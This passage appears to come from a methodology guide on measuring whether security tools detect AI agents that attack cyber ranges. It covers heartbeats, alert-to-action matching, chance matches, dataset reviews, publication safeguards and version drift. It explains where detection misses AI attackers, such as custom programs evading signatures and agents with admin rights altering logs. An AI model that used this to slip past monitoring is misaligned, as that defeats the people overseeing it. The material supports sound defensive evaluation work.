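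Events from the scheduled tasks on the workstation and the Linux server did reach the SIEM, but neither task raised an alert. The SIEM may have no active rule for this technique, or the rule may look for a field name that the stored events don't use. The evaluator can compare one of the stored events with the rule's conditions. Repairing only the file server would probably raise the total to 11 alerts, because its scheduled task would still raise no alert.

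An evaluator has to wait at least as long as these delays before marking a test as missed. Stopping after two minutes would have meant missing both password tests. Some products need a much longer wait, and Defender's hourly reporting can also hide the second of two tests that trigger the same rule.

Even with a "yes" in the SIEM column, the record may be incomplete. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) converted the same simulated ransomware attack into three log formats. A simple automated defender detected all five stages in every format, but in one format, which stored processes and network connections in separate rows, it identified the correct source of only three. A second defender that joined the rows identified the source of all five. The evaluator should therefore check that each event still includes the account, computer and process that an analyst would need.

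### How much a few tests can prove

Small losses at each stage add up. If collection succeeds 95% of the time, forwarding 90% and rule matching 80%, and the failures are independent, the share of actions that raise an alert is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68%

Perfect rules would raise this to 86%, while perfect forwarding would raise it only to 76%, so an evaluator with these figures should work on the rules first.

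The failures may not be independent. A 95% collection rate can mean that every computer loses one event in 20, or that one computer in 20 sends nothing. In the second case, an AI agent that worked only on a computer that sends nothing would leave no alerts, so the coverage table needs a row for each computer.

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. Suppose a sensor detects an action in 20 of 20 trials. The highest miss rate *m* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

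(1 − *m*)²⁰ = 0.05

This gives an *m* of about 14%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the evaluator would need 59 detections in 59 trials. The trials must also be independent and resemble the actions that matter, so twenty repetitions of one test on one workstation are weak evidence about a file server.

### Checks before, during and after a run

Sensors can fail after they pass a test, so the evaluator also needs a heartbeat from every host. A heartbeat is a harmless event that a script creates at regular intervals, with a number that increases each time. A host that sends one every five minutes would send about 185 during a 15.4-hour run. If 15 in a row are missing, the host stopped reporting for about 75 minutes. Scattered gaps more likely mean that an overloaded log or connection is losing events.

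The heartbeat should follow the same route as the evidence. A status message from the forwarding program shows that the program is running, but not that it still reads the Windows Security log. Starting a harmless program with a recognisable name tests the audit policy, the log and the forwarding together. A simple rule that raises a separate alert for each heartbeat also tests the SIEM's rules. Network sensors need their own heartbeat, such as a scheduled connection across each part of the network. The evaluator leaves these alerts out of the results.

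The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run the atomic tests on every host, repair any faults and repeat the tests. Then run a short chained operation.
2. Restore the range to its saved state, and close the test alerts in every console. Restoring a virtual machine does not clear alerts on a vendor's servers.
3. Confirm that heartbeats arrive from every restored host. Software can automate this, as Prinos and Brush did with checks that stopped a run for serious faults and only warned about minor ones.
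4. During the run, watch the heartbeats from outside the range and note when any gap begins and ends. Running atomic tests at this stage could mix their alerts with the agent's.
5. After the run, copy the local logs and compare them with the SIEM. Repeat a few atomic tests before rebuilding the machines, because a test that worked before the run and fails now suggests that a sensor broke in between.
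6. Replay a sample of the agent's own actions.

If a monitoring system that protects people outside the range fails, the evaluator should stop the run immediately.

### What scripted tests miss

Security products may recognise a well-known test without recognising the behaviour it imitates. Donohue notes that Atomic Red Team's files can, and probably should, trigger antivirus alerts. Such an alert shows the product can report to the SIEM, but an AI agent that writes its own program for the same purpose may not trigger an alert. The evaluator should check what each alert matched, and add some private tests that produce the same effect without the public files.

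AI-based detectors have a similar problem because a language model may have been trained on the public tests. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) reduces this risk by hiding the technique numbers and using labels from an ATT&CK version newer than the models' training data. This makes it harder for a model to recall the right label, but the test's commands could still be in its training data.

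A technique also has many variants, and Shen and colleagues found that products could detect one and miss another. Evaluators can't test every variant in advance, so it is more practical to choose some tests afterwards, based on what the AI agent did.

Suppose 20 of an agent's 50 relevant actions left no event. The evaluator picks 10 of the 20 at random and repeats them on a clean, isolated copy of the range, with the same accounts and settings. If the sensors record 3 of the 10 and miss the other 7, they probably failed during the original run when the agent took those 3 actions, and they probably can't record the other 7 under the current settings. The replay scripts could help a real attacker, so the evaluator should keep them private and publish only the results.

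Leftover alerts can also distort later runs, as they did in Prinos and Brush's early trials. If an evaluator can't clear a machine's history from a product, they should run the atomic tests on a separate copy of that machine.

### When to discard or flag a run

An evaluator could simply discard every run in which a sensor lost data, but that might bias the results. An agent that causes a great deal of activity is more likely to overload a log, so the evaluator would throw out some of the noisiest attacks. The following rule treats small losses more leniently:

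| What the evaluator finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| A host sends no heartbeat before the agent starts | Don't start the run |
| A required source is silent for more than 15 minutes on a host the agent used, and no local log fills the gap | Discard the run's detection results |
| The SIEM missed events that remain in a local log | Flag the run, apply the rules to the recovered events, and report those alerts separately |
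| A shorter gap, a few dropped events, or a silent host that the agent never used | Keep the results, but flag the run and give the time and host |
| The agent's own actions stopped a sensor | Keep the run and report the lost sensor as a result |

The 15-minute limit equals three missed heartbeats, and a team with faster attacks might choose a shorter one. The evaluator should set the limit before the first run, and someone who has not seen the alerts should apply the rule.

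The evaluator can still use a run with invalid detection results to determine whether the agent reached its goal, unless the failed tool was supposed to block the agent. The evaluator should publish how many runs had invalid detection results and why. If the tools raised an alert in 9 of 17 valid runs (53%) and the evaluator discarded the detection results of 3 more, the alert rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 45% (9 runs) to 60% (12 runs).

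## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

To find out why some of an agent's actions raised no alerts, an evaluator has to put the actions, the events on each machine and the alerts on one timeline, sometimes months after deleting the range.

### What to keep

| Record | Question it helps answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript and tool calls | What did the agent try, and what output did it receive? | The agent may be wrong about its own success |
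| Packet capture | What data crossed the network? | Encryption hides most of the content |
| Flow records | Which machines communicated, when, and how much did they send? | No content |
| Host events | Which account and process acted on a machine? | Only what the audit policy selects |
| Raw EDR data | What did the product record besides its alerts? | The vendor chooses the fields and may limit exports |
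| Alerts | What would a security team have seen? | Some arrive late or merge with older incidents |
| Configuration files | Which rules, settings and versions were active? | They leave out the logic on a vendor's servers |
| Disk and memory snapshots | What did the agent leave on a machine? | Each covers a single moment |

A tool call is a request from the model to the agent program, for example to run a command. The program should save each call's exact text, output, and start and end times. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) publishes such logs from language models that attacked a company test network. The testers could also replay an attack or check a stolen password on that network before classifying the result, which is a good reason to save a copy of the range.

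Network records of encrypted traffic still show addresses, times and sizes. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) analyses a two-day experiment in which professionals attacked a simulated company, and reports that their activity could be followed from Suricata's records even where encryption hid the content. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods of inferring an AI agent's behaviour from its traffic and found useful but uneven signals. Network records can therefore support the transcript but not replace it. In a range, the evaluator often controls both ends of a connection and can sometimes save the session keys to decrypt the traffic later.

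The vendor deletes raw EDR data when the contract's retention period ends, so the evaluator should export it after every run and check that the export has the same fields as the vendor's console.

### Putting the records on one timeline

Reconstructing a run depends first on synchronized clocks. By default, Active Directory tolerates a five-minute difference between two computers' clocks, so a range can work normally while its timestamps are too far apart to match. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) captured system, network and browser logs simultaneously to align their timelines, but this does not correct a wrong clock.

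The evaluator can then reconstruct a run in five steps:

1. Set every machine to the same time server, including the sensors and the computer that runs the agent program. Measure each clock's error before and after the run, and store the corrected times next to the originals.
2. Give each action an identifier, such as A17, and note its time, machine and account. If one command starts a script that does three things, use A17.1 to A17.3. Keep the identifiers out of the commands, where the agent or a detection rule could react to them.
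3. Look for events with the same machine, account and process shortly after the action.
4. Connect each alert to the event that triggered it, ideally through the event's record number. If the alert does not identify an event, match it to an action by machine, account, process and time.
5. Label the action as not recorded, recorded without an alert, alert raised, or blocked.

Step 3 often requires more than one event. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated logs, 70.1% of the attack actions that full logs could establish needed at least two records. For example, one record may give only the ID of the process that created a file, and another may connect that ID to a program. The benchmark also supports starting from the attacker-side log, because eleven language models that had to investigate from telemetry found sufficient evidence for only 44.3% of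 the actions they could have established.

Timestamps are a weak guide to which action caused an event when actions follow each other closely. In *CAM-LDS*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) left at least 15 seconds between the steps of their scripted attacks because some events arrive late. An AI agent may run several commands in one second. Adding pauses would change the run, so it is better to match events to actions by account and process.

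Detection rules should not supply the labels. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested AI analysts using Sigma rules to decide which events were malicious. The same method would be circular in a test of the rules themselves, because an action that no rule matched would never count as missed.

### Four actions and three alerts

Suppose an agent performs four actions in a range without a network sensor, and the security tools raise three alerts:

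- At 10:25:00, the SIEM raises an alert because a backup program is reading many files on the file server. This is ordinary activity.
- At 10:31:01, the EDR product blocks a program on a workstation.
- At 10:38:00, the SIEM raises an alert about a scheduled task that the agent created on the file server 18 minutes earlier.

The evaluator matches each alert to every action on the same machine in the preceding minute, then in the preceding thirty minutes. For the last column, the evaluator also uses the account, process and event behind each alert.

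| Action | One minute | Thirty minutes | All details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 10:02:00: looks for open services on the file server | Not recorded | Alert raised | Not recorded |
| A2, 10:10:00: logs on to the file server as an administrator | Recorded without an alert | Alert raised | Recorded without an alert |
| A3, 10:20:00: creates a scheduled task on the file server | Recorded without an alert | Alert raised | Alert raised |
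| A4, 10:31:00: starts a credential theft program on the workstation | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The tools actually responded to two of the four actions (50%). The one-minute window gives 25% because it misses the delayed alert. The thirty-minute window gives 100% because the backup alert counts as a response to three actions that did not cause it. No intermediate window would fix this, because any window long enough to include the delayed alert also matches the backup alert to A2 and A3.

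Even thirty minutes can be too short for a product that reports some events only once an hour, as Microsoft Defender does.

### Estimating chance matches

Some alerts don't identify the event that triggered them, so the evaluator has to match them to actions using a time window. To estimate how many of these matches are coincidences, the evaluator can shift all the action times by the same amount, such as two hours, and match them to the unshifted alerts. The share of actions that match an alert after the shift, averaged over several shifts, estimates the share that match by chance.

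The shifted actions can still match alerts that the agent's other actions caused, which makes the share of matches attributed to chance too high. Placing the actions at the same time of day in a recording of ordinary activity without an attack gives a better estimate.

If a coincidence is equally likely for every action, the true share of actions with an alert is:

true share = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

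Suppose an agent performs 50 actions:

| | One minute | Thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that match an alert | 14 (28%) | 32 (64%) |
| Average after shifting the times | 1 (2%) | 20 (40%) |
| Estimated true matches | 13 (27%) | 20 (40%) |

The longer window probably found seven delayed alerts that the shorter one missed. But the calculation doesn't identify which 20 of the 32 matches are real, so the evaluator has to check each match before labelling any action. The evaluator should also choose the window before seeing the results and publish the share of matches expected by chance for that window.

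### Storage and retention

Packet capture can take up the most space. A range whose traffic averages 50 megabits a second for ten hours produces:

50 megabits × 36,000 seconds / 8 = 225,000 megabytes, or 225 GB

Twenty such runs need 4.5 TB. At the rate Boboila and colleagues measured, the sensors' events would add only about 36 GB per run. A memory snapshot of 20 machines with 8 GB each would add 160 GB.

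The evaluator doesn't have to keep everything for the same time. One possible scheme is:

| Records | How long to keep them |
|---|---|
| Transcripts, tool calls, labelled actions, alerts, flow records and configuration files | As long as anyone relies on the results |
| Host events and raw EDR data | Two years, so that the evaluator can apply new detection rules to old runs |
| Full packet capture | Six months after publication, then only the traffic around each action |
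| Disk and memory snapshots | Until a second person has checked the reconstruction |

If someone disputes a run, the evaluator should keep all its records until they have settled the dispute.

### The ADS-24 recordings

ADS-24 is a fictional maintenance and purchasing network of 37 virtual machines in Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used it to test automated defenders in 134 two-hour attacks. The attacker, an autonomous program called Lore, chooses its actions with machine-learning models and fixed heuristics, so recordings of its attacks may not resemble those of a language model that writes its own commands.

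The public dataset, *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026), is 546.7 MB. Wazuh collected Windows and Linux logs, Sysmon events and records from Snort, an open-source IDS. Wazuh used its default rules and 586 Sigma rules. The dataset also includes logs of what Lore, the defenders and the simulated users did. The midnight runs always had a defender that did nothing, so they are the most useful for studying an uninterrupted attack.

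The files are small partly because the Wazuh agents sent only events that matched a rule. If an action is missing from them, a researcher can't tell whether the machine failed to record it or recorded an event that matched no rule. The listed files include no packet captures, so nobody can test a new network rule on the original traffic.

Nyberg and colleagues matched alerts to types of attack step using a computer, address or account named in the alert. They also recorded periods without an attack, in which every match had to be false. In each 30-second interval, the chance of a false match for a given attack step was 1.7% without simulated users and 3.3% with them. If the intervals were independent, the chance of at least one false match with users present would be:

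- 1 − 0.967² = 6% in one minute
- 1 − 0.967⁶⁰ = 87% in thirty minutes

False alerts tend to come in bursts, so the second figure is probably too high. It still suggests that a small error rate can make a long window almost useless.

The dataset also flags runs with known faults. In some of these runs, a defender that blocked a machine's traffic also stopped that machine from sending alerts. Without the flag, a researcher might conclude that the attacker had become quieter.

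### Other public datasets

Landauer and colleagues recorded scripted attacks on a small Linux network with no simulated users, so nearly every event in an attack period comes from the attack. *The AInception Dataset* is far larger and covers three fictional military operations. In *Windows-APT 2025 Dataset*, Mozaffari, Yazdinejad and Dehghantanha (2026) used Caldera to attack Windows computers.

*GridStratLLM* comes closest to a test of AI attackers, because language models planned its attacks. But those attacks targeted smart power grid equipment, and comparable public recordings from a company network are hard to find.

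Few public datasets include commercial EDR data. *ATLASv2* (Riddle, Westfall and Bates, 2024) contains VMware Carbon Black Cloud events recorded while two researchers used the attacked computers for their daily work. The ordinary activity is real, but the attacks and the product version are old.

| Dataset | Attacker | Size | Sensors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-24 | Lore | 134 attacks, 546.7 MB | Wazuh, Sysmon, Linux audit logs, Snort | Lore's own action log |
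| CAM-LDS | Scripts | 34 attacks with 243 different steps | 18 sources, including Wazuh and Suricata | ATT&CK techniques from the timestamped attacker log |
| AInception | Multi-step attacks, at least some of them scripted | 15 simulations, 133.6 GB | Windows and Linux logs, Sysmon, Suricata | Attack timelines, and labels for some events |
| GridStratLLM | Plans from five language models | 436 attacks in about 24 hours | Network traffic, control-system data, log messages | Data from the attack scripts |
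| Windows-APT 2025 | Caldera | 36 scenarios | Wazuh, Sysmon | ATT&CK techniques |
| ATLASv2 | Researchers | 10 scenarios | Windows logs, Sysmon, Carbon Black Cloud | Type of attack |

For studying false alarms, *DEDALE* has two weeks of ordinary activity followed by an eight-day attack.

Older datasets are now mainly of historical interest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, released recordings of attacks on monitored computers in its Transparent Computing and OpTC datasets. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) created new recordings because many existing datasets, including one from Transparent Computing, had too few of the required attack events or imprecise labels. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (2024) notes that researchers found errors in the popular CSE-CIC-IDS2018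 dataset, which covers 450 machines but has no labels for its host logs.

### Protecting the records

An agent that gains administrator rights on a machine can change or delete the logs stored there, so the evaluator should rely on the copies in the research store, which the agent cannot reach. In ADS-24, neither Lore nor the defenders could reach the part of the network that held the monitoring servers, and Lore's own log was outside the simulated network.

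After each run, the evaluator should calculate a hash of every file. A hash is a short code that changes if the file's content changes. The hashes should be stored separately from the files, because anyone who can replace both a file and its hash can hide the change. The ADS-24 dataset comes with MD5 hashes, which reveal a damaged download. SHA-256 protects better against deliberate changes, because people can create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

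### What to publish

A fictional company's records can contain the evaluator's access keys, software licences and real internet addresses, even though the company has no real staff to protect. The evaluator should replace each secret with a consistent placeholder, such as PASSWORD-3, so that readers can see where the agent reused a password. Secrets are hard to find in packet captures and memory snapshots, so those files need a separate review or should stay private. The security vendor's contract may also restrict the release of alerts.

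*Data4Cyber* (2026), a power-grid dataset, identifies channels that researchers should exclude when training a detector because those channels would reveal the correct label. In a range, the address of the agent's starting machine could also reveal it. A detector that learned this address would score well on the dataset but fail on any other network.

Full transcripts could also help attackers. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 session logs from an AI security tool and cites a finding that a lack of expert examples, not basic ability, limits language models in cybersecurity. Mayoral-Vilches's company built the tool, so it has an interest in presenting such logs as valuable. Training on weaker models' transcripts would probably do little for models that complete AISI's ranges, but someone could use a frontier model's transcript to train a smaller model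 without safeguards.

Published transcripts may enter the training data of future models, which could then repeat the route through a range from memory. Evaluators can add a canary string, unique text that lets developers find the files and leave them out. This works only if developers cooperate, and an excerpt copied to another website may lose the string. An evaluator who plans to reuse a range should keep its full transcripts private.

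Defenders still need to learn what AI attackers look like in their logs. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type, time and label of each action, plus any events and alerts the licences allow, after removing commands that would work as attack instructions. The evaluator can share the exact commands and packet captures with researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

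## Keeping results comparable as products change

An evaluator who tests one AI model in March and another in September will probably use different versions of the same security products. If the second model triggers more alerts, its activity may have been easier to detect, or the vendor may have improved its detection between the tests.

### What can change between two tests

| What changes | Example of the effect | Can the evaluator freeze it? |
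|---|---|---|
| Signatures and other detection content | A new signature matches a tool that both AI models use | Usually, for a limited time |
| Agent software | A new version records an extra type of event | Usually, for a limited time |
| Prebuilt SIEM rules | A new exception removes an alert | Yes |
| Models on the vendor's servers | The same file gets a different verdict | No, the evaluator can only disconnect them |
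| Automatic response | The product restricts an account sooner and ends the attack early | The settings, but not how the vendor's software decides |
| Operating system patches | A patch closes the AI agent's route | Yes |
| State left by earlier runs | Old alerts raise a machine's risk score | No, but a full clean-up removes most of it |

These parts change at different speeds. CrowdStrike separates its agent software, which it calls the sensor, from detection content that it sends out between sensor releases. *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the machine-learning models on each computer arrive with the sensor, and that customers can stay one or two sensor versions behind. Mount Holyoke, a US college that uses the product, lists about ten ordinary sensor releases a year, plus long-term versions that come out in June and December and have 12 months of support.

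The content changes much faster. A CrowdStrike executive testified to the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) that the company released 10 to 12 content updates every day. An evaluator who froze only the sensor could receive about 150 content updates during a two-week test.

The executive was testifying about an update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crash would have ended any AI run on an affected range. Customers have since gained more control. According to CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, they can delay content by up to 72 hours, pause it, or pin it to a chosen version. They can't pause system-critical content, although the documentation lists a pin option for it. An evaluator should check that the pinned version doesn't change.

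Elastic Defend has a slower update schedule. According to an answer on Elastic's forum, in *How often does Elastic Defend integration auto update signatures*, Elastic updates most malware models monthly, behaviour rules twice a month, and lists of harmless files almost daily. Each computer checks for updates once an hour. Elastic's *Configure updates for protection artifacts* describes a setting that freezes all this content at the version from a chosen date. After 18 months, a customer already using that version can keep it, but nobody can select it again. A team that deletes its settings between tests may therefore be unable to recreate those settings.

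Elastic releases the rules for its SIEM separately from the software and numbers each release. Elastic's *Downloadable rule updates* lists 20 new and 10 updated rules in the release of 8 January 2025.

Microsoft updates Defender's antivirus engine and platform every month and does not support versions more than two releases old. Engine updates arrive with the signatures, so an evaluator who updates the signatures may unknowingly change the engine too. A March 2024 release reduced false positives from attack surface reduction rules, which could have lowered the alert count in a range even if the attacker did the same things.

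Microsoft used to update Defender's EDR sensor through the monthly Windows update. In late May 2026, it began delivering sensor updates separately, starting with Windows 10 (Microsoft, 2026). On computers that have switched, skipping the monthly Windows update no longer keeps the sensor at one version. The new updates rarely need a restart, so the sensor could change in the middle of a run without any visible interruption. Administrators can go back to the version that came with Windows, or to the previous version if the computer has a backup of it.

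### Public rules can become quieter

Newer rules do not always raise more alerts. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) studied the histories of 6,859 rules from Sigma and from the SIEM vendor Splunk. The detection logic changed at least once in about 56% of the rules. Among those, the median time to the first change was 60 days for Sigma and 148 days for Splunk. More than half of the changed rules both gained and lost conditions over time.

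Exceptions in Sigma's rules mostly accumulate. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) found that maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times over nine years and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. An evaluator who updates Sigma may therefore see fewer alerts from an old rule, while new rules raise the total.

Changes that narrow a rule are easy to overlook. In about 31% of these cases, the maintainers only added a value to an existing list, so the number of conditions stayed the same. One such edit also left the date in the rule's file unchanged, but comparing file hashes would reveal it.

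Labels can also change. In April 2026, Sigma's maintainers moved all their rules to version 19 of ATT&CK, which renames the category "Defense Evasion" to "Stealth" and splits off part of it. An evaluator who counts alerts by category would see "Defense Evasion" disappear, even though the rules match the same events. Rule identifiers and ATT&CK technique numbers are safer for comparisons over time.

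The latest version of a public rule can also be faulty. Long and Evans describe a Splunk rule meant to detect users who create access keys for someone else. A 2022 rewrite briefly reversed the condition, so the rule matched users who created keys for themselves. A numbered release that has passed the evaluator's own tests is a better choice than the repository's current version.

### Holding the products still

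Evaluators can build the frozen installation in five steps:

1. Download the chosen version of every agent, rule set and update package, and store the files with their hashes. Elastic lets customers replace its download address with their own server. Microsoft publishes dated packages for adding Defender updates to a Windows installation image.
2. Install everything, then switch off automatic updates or pin the versions.
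3. Take a snapshot of every machine at the same time. Restoring only some machines can break the trust between a computer and its domain.
4. Before and after each run, have a script save a manifest, which is a list of the versions and settings on every machine. If the two manifests differ, something changed during the run.
5. After the run, restore the snapshot and clear the alerts, restrictions and risk scores on the vendor's servers.

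The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If a snapshot of Elastic Defend still has automatic updates on, each restored computer will check for new content within about an hour, so ten runs from the same snapshot could use several versions of that content.

This procedure does not freeze the models on a vendor's servers. Prinos and Brush disconnected Defender from those models, yet the number of automatic blocks still varied ninefold within two days, and they eventually accepted some drift as unavoidable. For products like this, the evaluator has to measure the change or spread it evenly across the AI models being evaluated.

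### Alternating the AI models

Suppose updates add 1.5 alerts a day to every attack. The evaluator has two AI models, A and B, and time for one run a day over eight days. The order of the runs decides how much the updates distort the comparison:

| Order of runs | Average day for A | Average day for B | Extra alerts for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A B B B B | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| A B A B A B A B | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
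| A B B A A B B A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Alternating runs between models removes most of the distortion from product changes, and reversing the order of every second pair removes the rest if the change is steady. A sudden change can still affect one model more than another, so the manifests should show which runs came before it.

A team with enough licences can also run both models at the same time, each in its own copy of the range with its own tenant. Sharing a tenant would save money, but alerts from one attack could affect how the product treats the other attack.

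An evaluator cannot alternate between models A and B when B comes out six months after A. The evaluator can instead test A again alongside B, if the developer still offers exactly the same version of A. This requires extra runs, but it allows a direct comparison of the two models under the same defences.

### A reference attack in every session

A reference attack is a fixed script that the evaluator repeats in every test session. Because the script does not change, a change in its alerts must come from the products or the range. The results of two sessions might be:

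| | Week one | Week three |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about the reference attack | 20 | 34 |
| Alerts about the AI model | 30 (model A) | 45 (model B) |
| AI model's alerts divided by the reference attack's | 1.50 | 1.32 |

B looks quieter than A once the alert counts are divided by the count for the reference attack. The raw counts make A look quieter because the tools raised 70% more alerts about the same script in week three.

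The ratio assumes that the updates multiplied the alerts about both attacks by the same factor. Other kinds of update would give the same 20 and 34 but require a different correction:

| What the updates did | B's alerts, adjusted to week one | Quieter model |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the count for every attack by 70% | 45 / 1.7 = 26 | B |
| Added 14 alerts to every attack | 45 − 14 = 31 | A, by one alert |
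| Added 14 alerts for something only the script does | 45 | A |

The evaluator can often tell these cases apart by listing the alerts by rule. If all 14 extra alerts come from one new rule for scheduled tasks, and B never scheduled a task, the ratio is misleading. Machine-learning alerts are harder to check this way. If the breakdown is inconclusive, the evaluator shouldn't rank the models.

Blocking also breaks the assumption, because a product that becomes more sensitive may stop an attack earlier and so raise fewer alerts. If the vendor's servers receive the same script every week, its detection models may also learn to recognise that script without getting better at detecting other attacks. The ratio would then make later AI models seem quieter than they are. To check for this, the evaluator can occasionally run a second script. If alerts from the regular script rise much more than alerts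 from the second, the vendor's models have probably adapted to the regular script.

Chance can also affect the ratios. If the reference attack had raised 30 alerts in week three instead of 34, both ratios would have been 1.50. The evaluator should run the reference attack several times in each session, including once at the start and once at the end, and report the range of results. Prinos and Brush warn that a single baseline attack may stop being representative after a few more attacks. Their attacker, NodeZero, also varied its route, so it could not serve as a fixed reference.

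A useful script includes the main kinds of action that AI agents take in the range. It should run with the same timing each time, followed by a full clean-up.

### Replaying stored telemetry

For written rules, the evaluator can often avoid using the ratio by running the stored telemetry from week one through the rules from week three. If model A's stored events now raise 48 alerts and model B's raised 45, B was slightly quieter under the same rules.

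To check the replay itself, the evaluator should first run the old events through the old rules, which should reproduce the original alerts. If the alerts differ, the stored data or the replay software has a fault.

Replay works best for rules that examine one event at a time. Dhananjeyan and U point out that the text of an ordinary Sigma rule fully determines whether a given record matches it. A rule with a threshold also needs the original event times, and one that detects previously unseen programs needs the event history.

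Replay has limits that more storage cannot remove:

- A new rule may need an event that the old sensors never recorded.
- If the new rule would have blocked the agent, the later alerts may belong to an attack that could not have happened.
- The evaluator can send an old file to the vendor's current cloud model, but not to a model that the vendor has retired. If the old verdict is missing from the records, it is lost.

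### A frozen arm and a current arm

Freezing product versions makes comparisons possible, but the frozen versions gradually stop resembling what companies use. In *Ruling the Unruly*, the study of Suricata rules at a commercial SOC, 4 of the 42 detected incidents were detected only by a recently introduced rule. A rule last updated in 2014 also helped detect incidents.

The loss may be smaller in a range. Rules for specific domain names contributed to more than 75% of those incidents, and such rules need constant updates because criminals change their domains. An AI agent in an isolated range contacts none of these domains, so behaviour rules matter more there, and some of those rules probably go out of date more slowly.

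Since neither choice serves both purposes, an evaluator can run two series of tests, one frozen and one current. In the frozen series, the evaluator keeps the same products and rules for as long as possible, with cloud functions switched off. In the current series, the evaluator installs the latest versions before each session, leaves those versions unchanged until the session ends, and keeps cloud functions on.

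Both arms start with the same local versions. Suppose that in March, the tools in each arm detect model A in 12 of 20 runs before it reaches its goal. In September, they detect model B in 6 of 20 runs in the frozen arm and 13 of 20 in the current arm. The frozen arm's results suggest that model B is harder to detect with March's tools, but the current arm's results suggest that companies with up-to-date products would be about as likely to notice it as they were to notice A in March.

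Open-source tools suit the frozen arm because no vendor can retire the installed copy. Commercial products can stay there for a shorter time, from a few months of support for a Defender version to 18 months for a selectable version of Elastic Defend's content. Before replacing an expired version, the evaluator should test the old and new versions in the same session, using the reference attack and at least one AI model. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much of the next change comes from the replacement.

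### The minimum to publish

Readers can judge whether two results are comparable if the evaluator publishes the following for each session:

- the dates and order of all runs, including reference attacks
- the exact AI model, agent program, instructions and token budget
- each security product's name, subscription tier and agent version, and the version or date of its detection content
- the release number and hash of each rule set, with any local changes
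- the operating system version and patches on each type of machine
- the update settings, and any version that changed during a run
- which cloud functions were on, and when the product could reach them
- whether the products could block attacks, the level of automatic response, and any exempt accounts
- what the clean-up removed, and anything it could not remove
- the reference attack's alert count in every repetition, listed by rule where possible

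The script for the reference attack can stay private. Its hash is enough to show later that the evaluator used the same one throughout.
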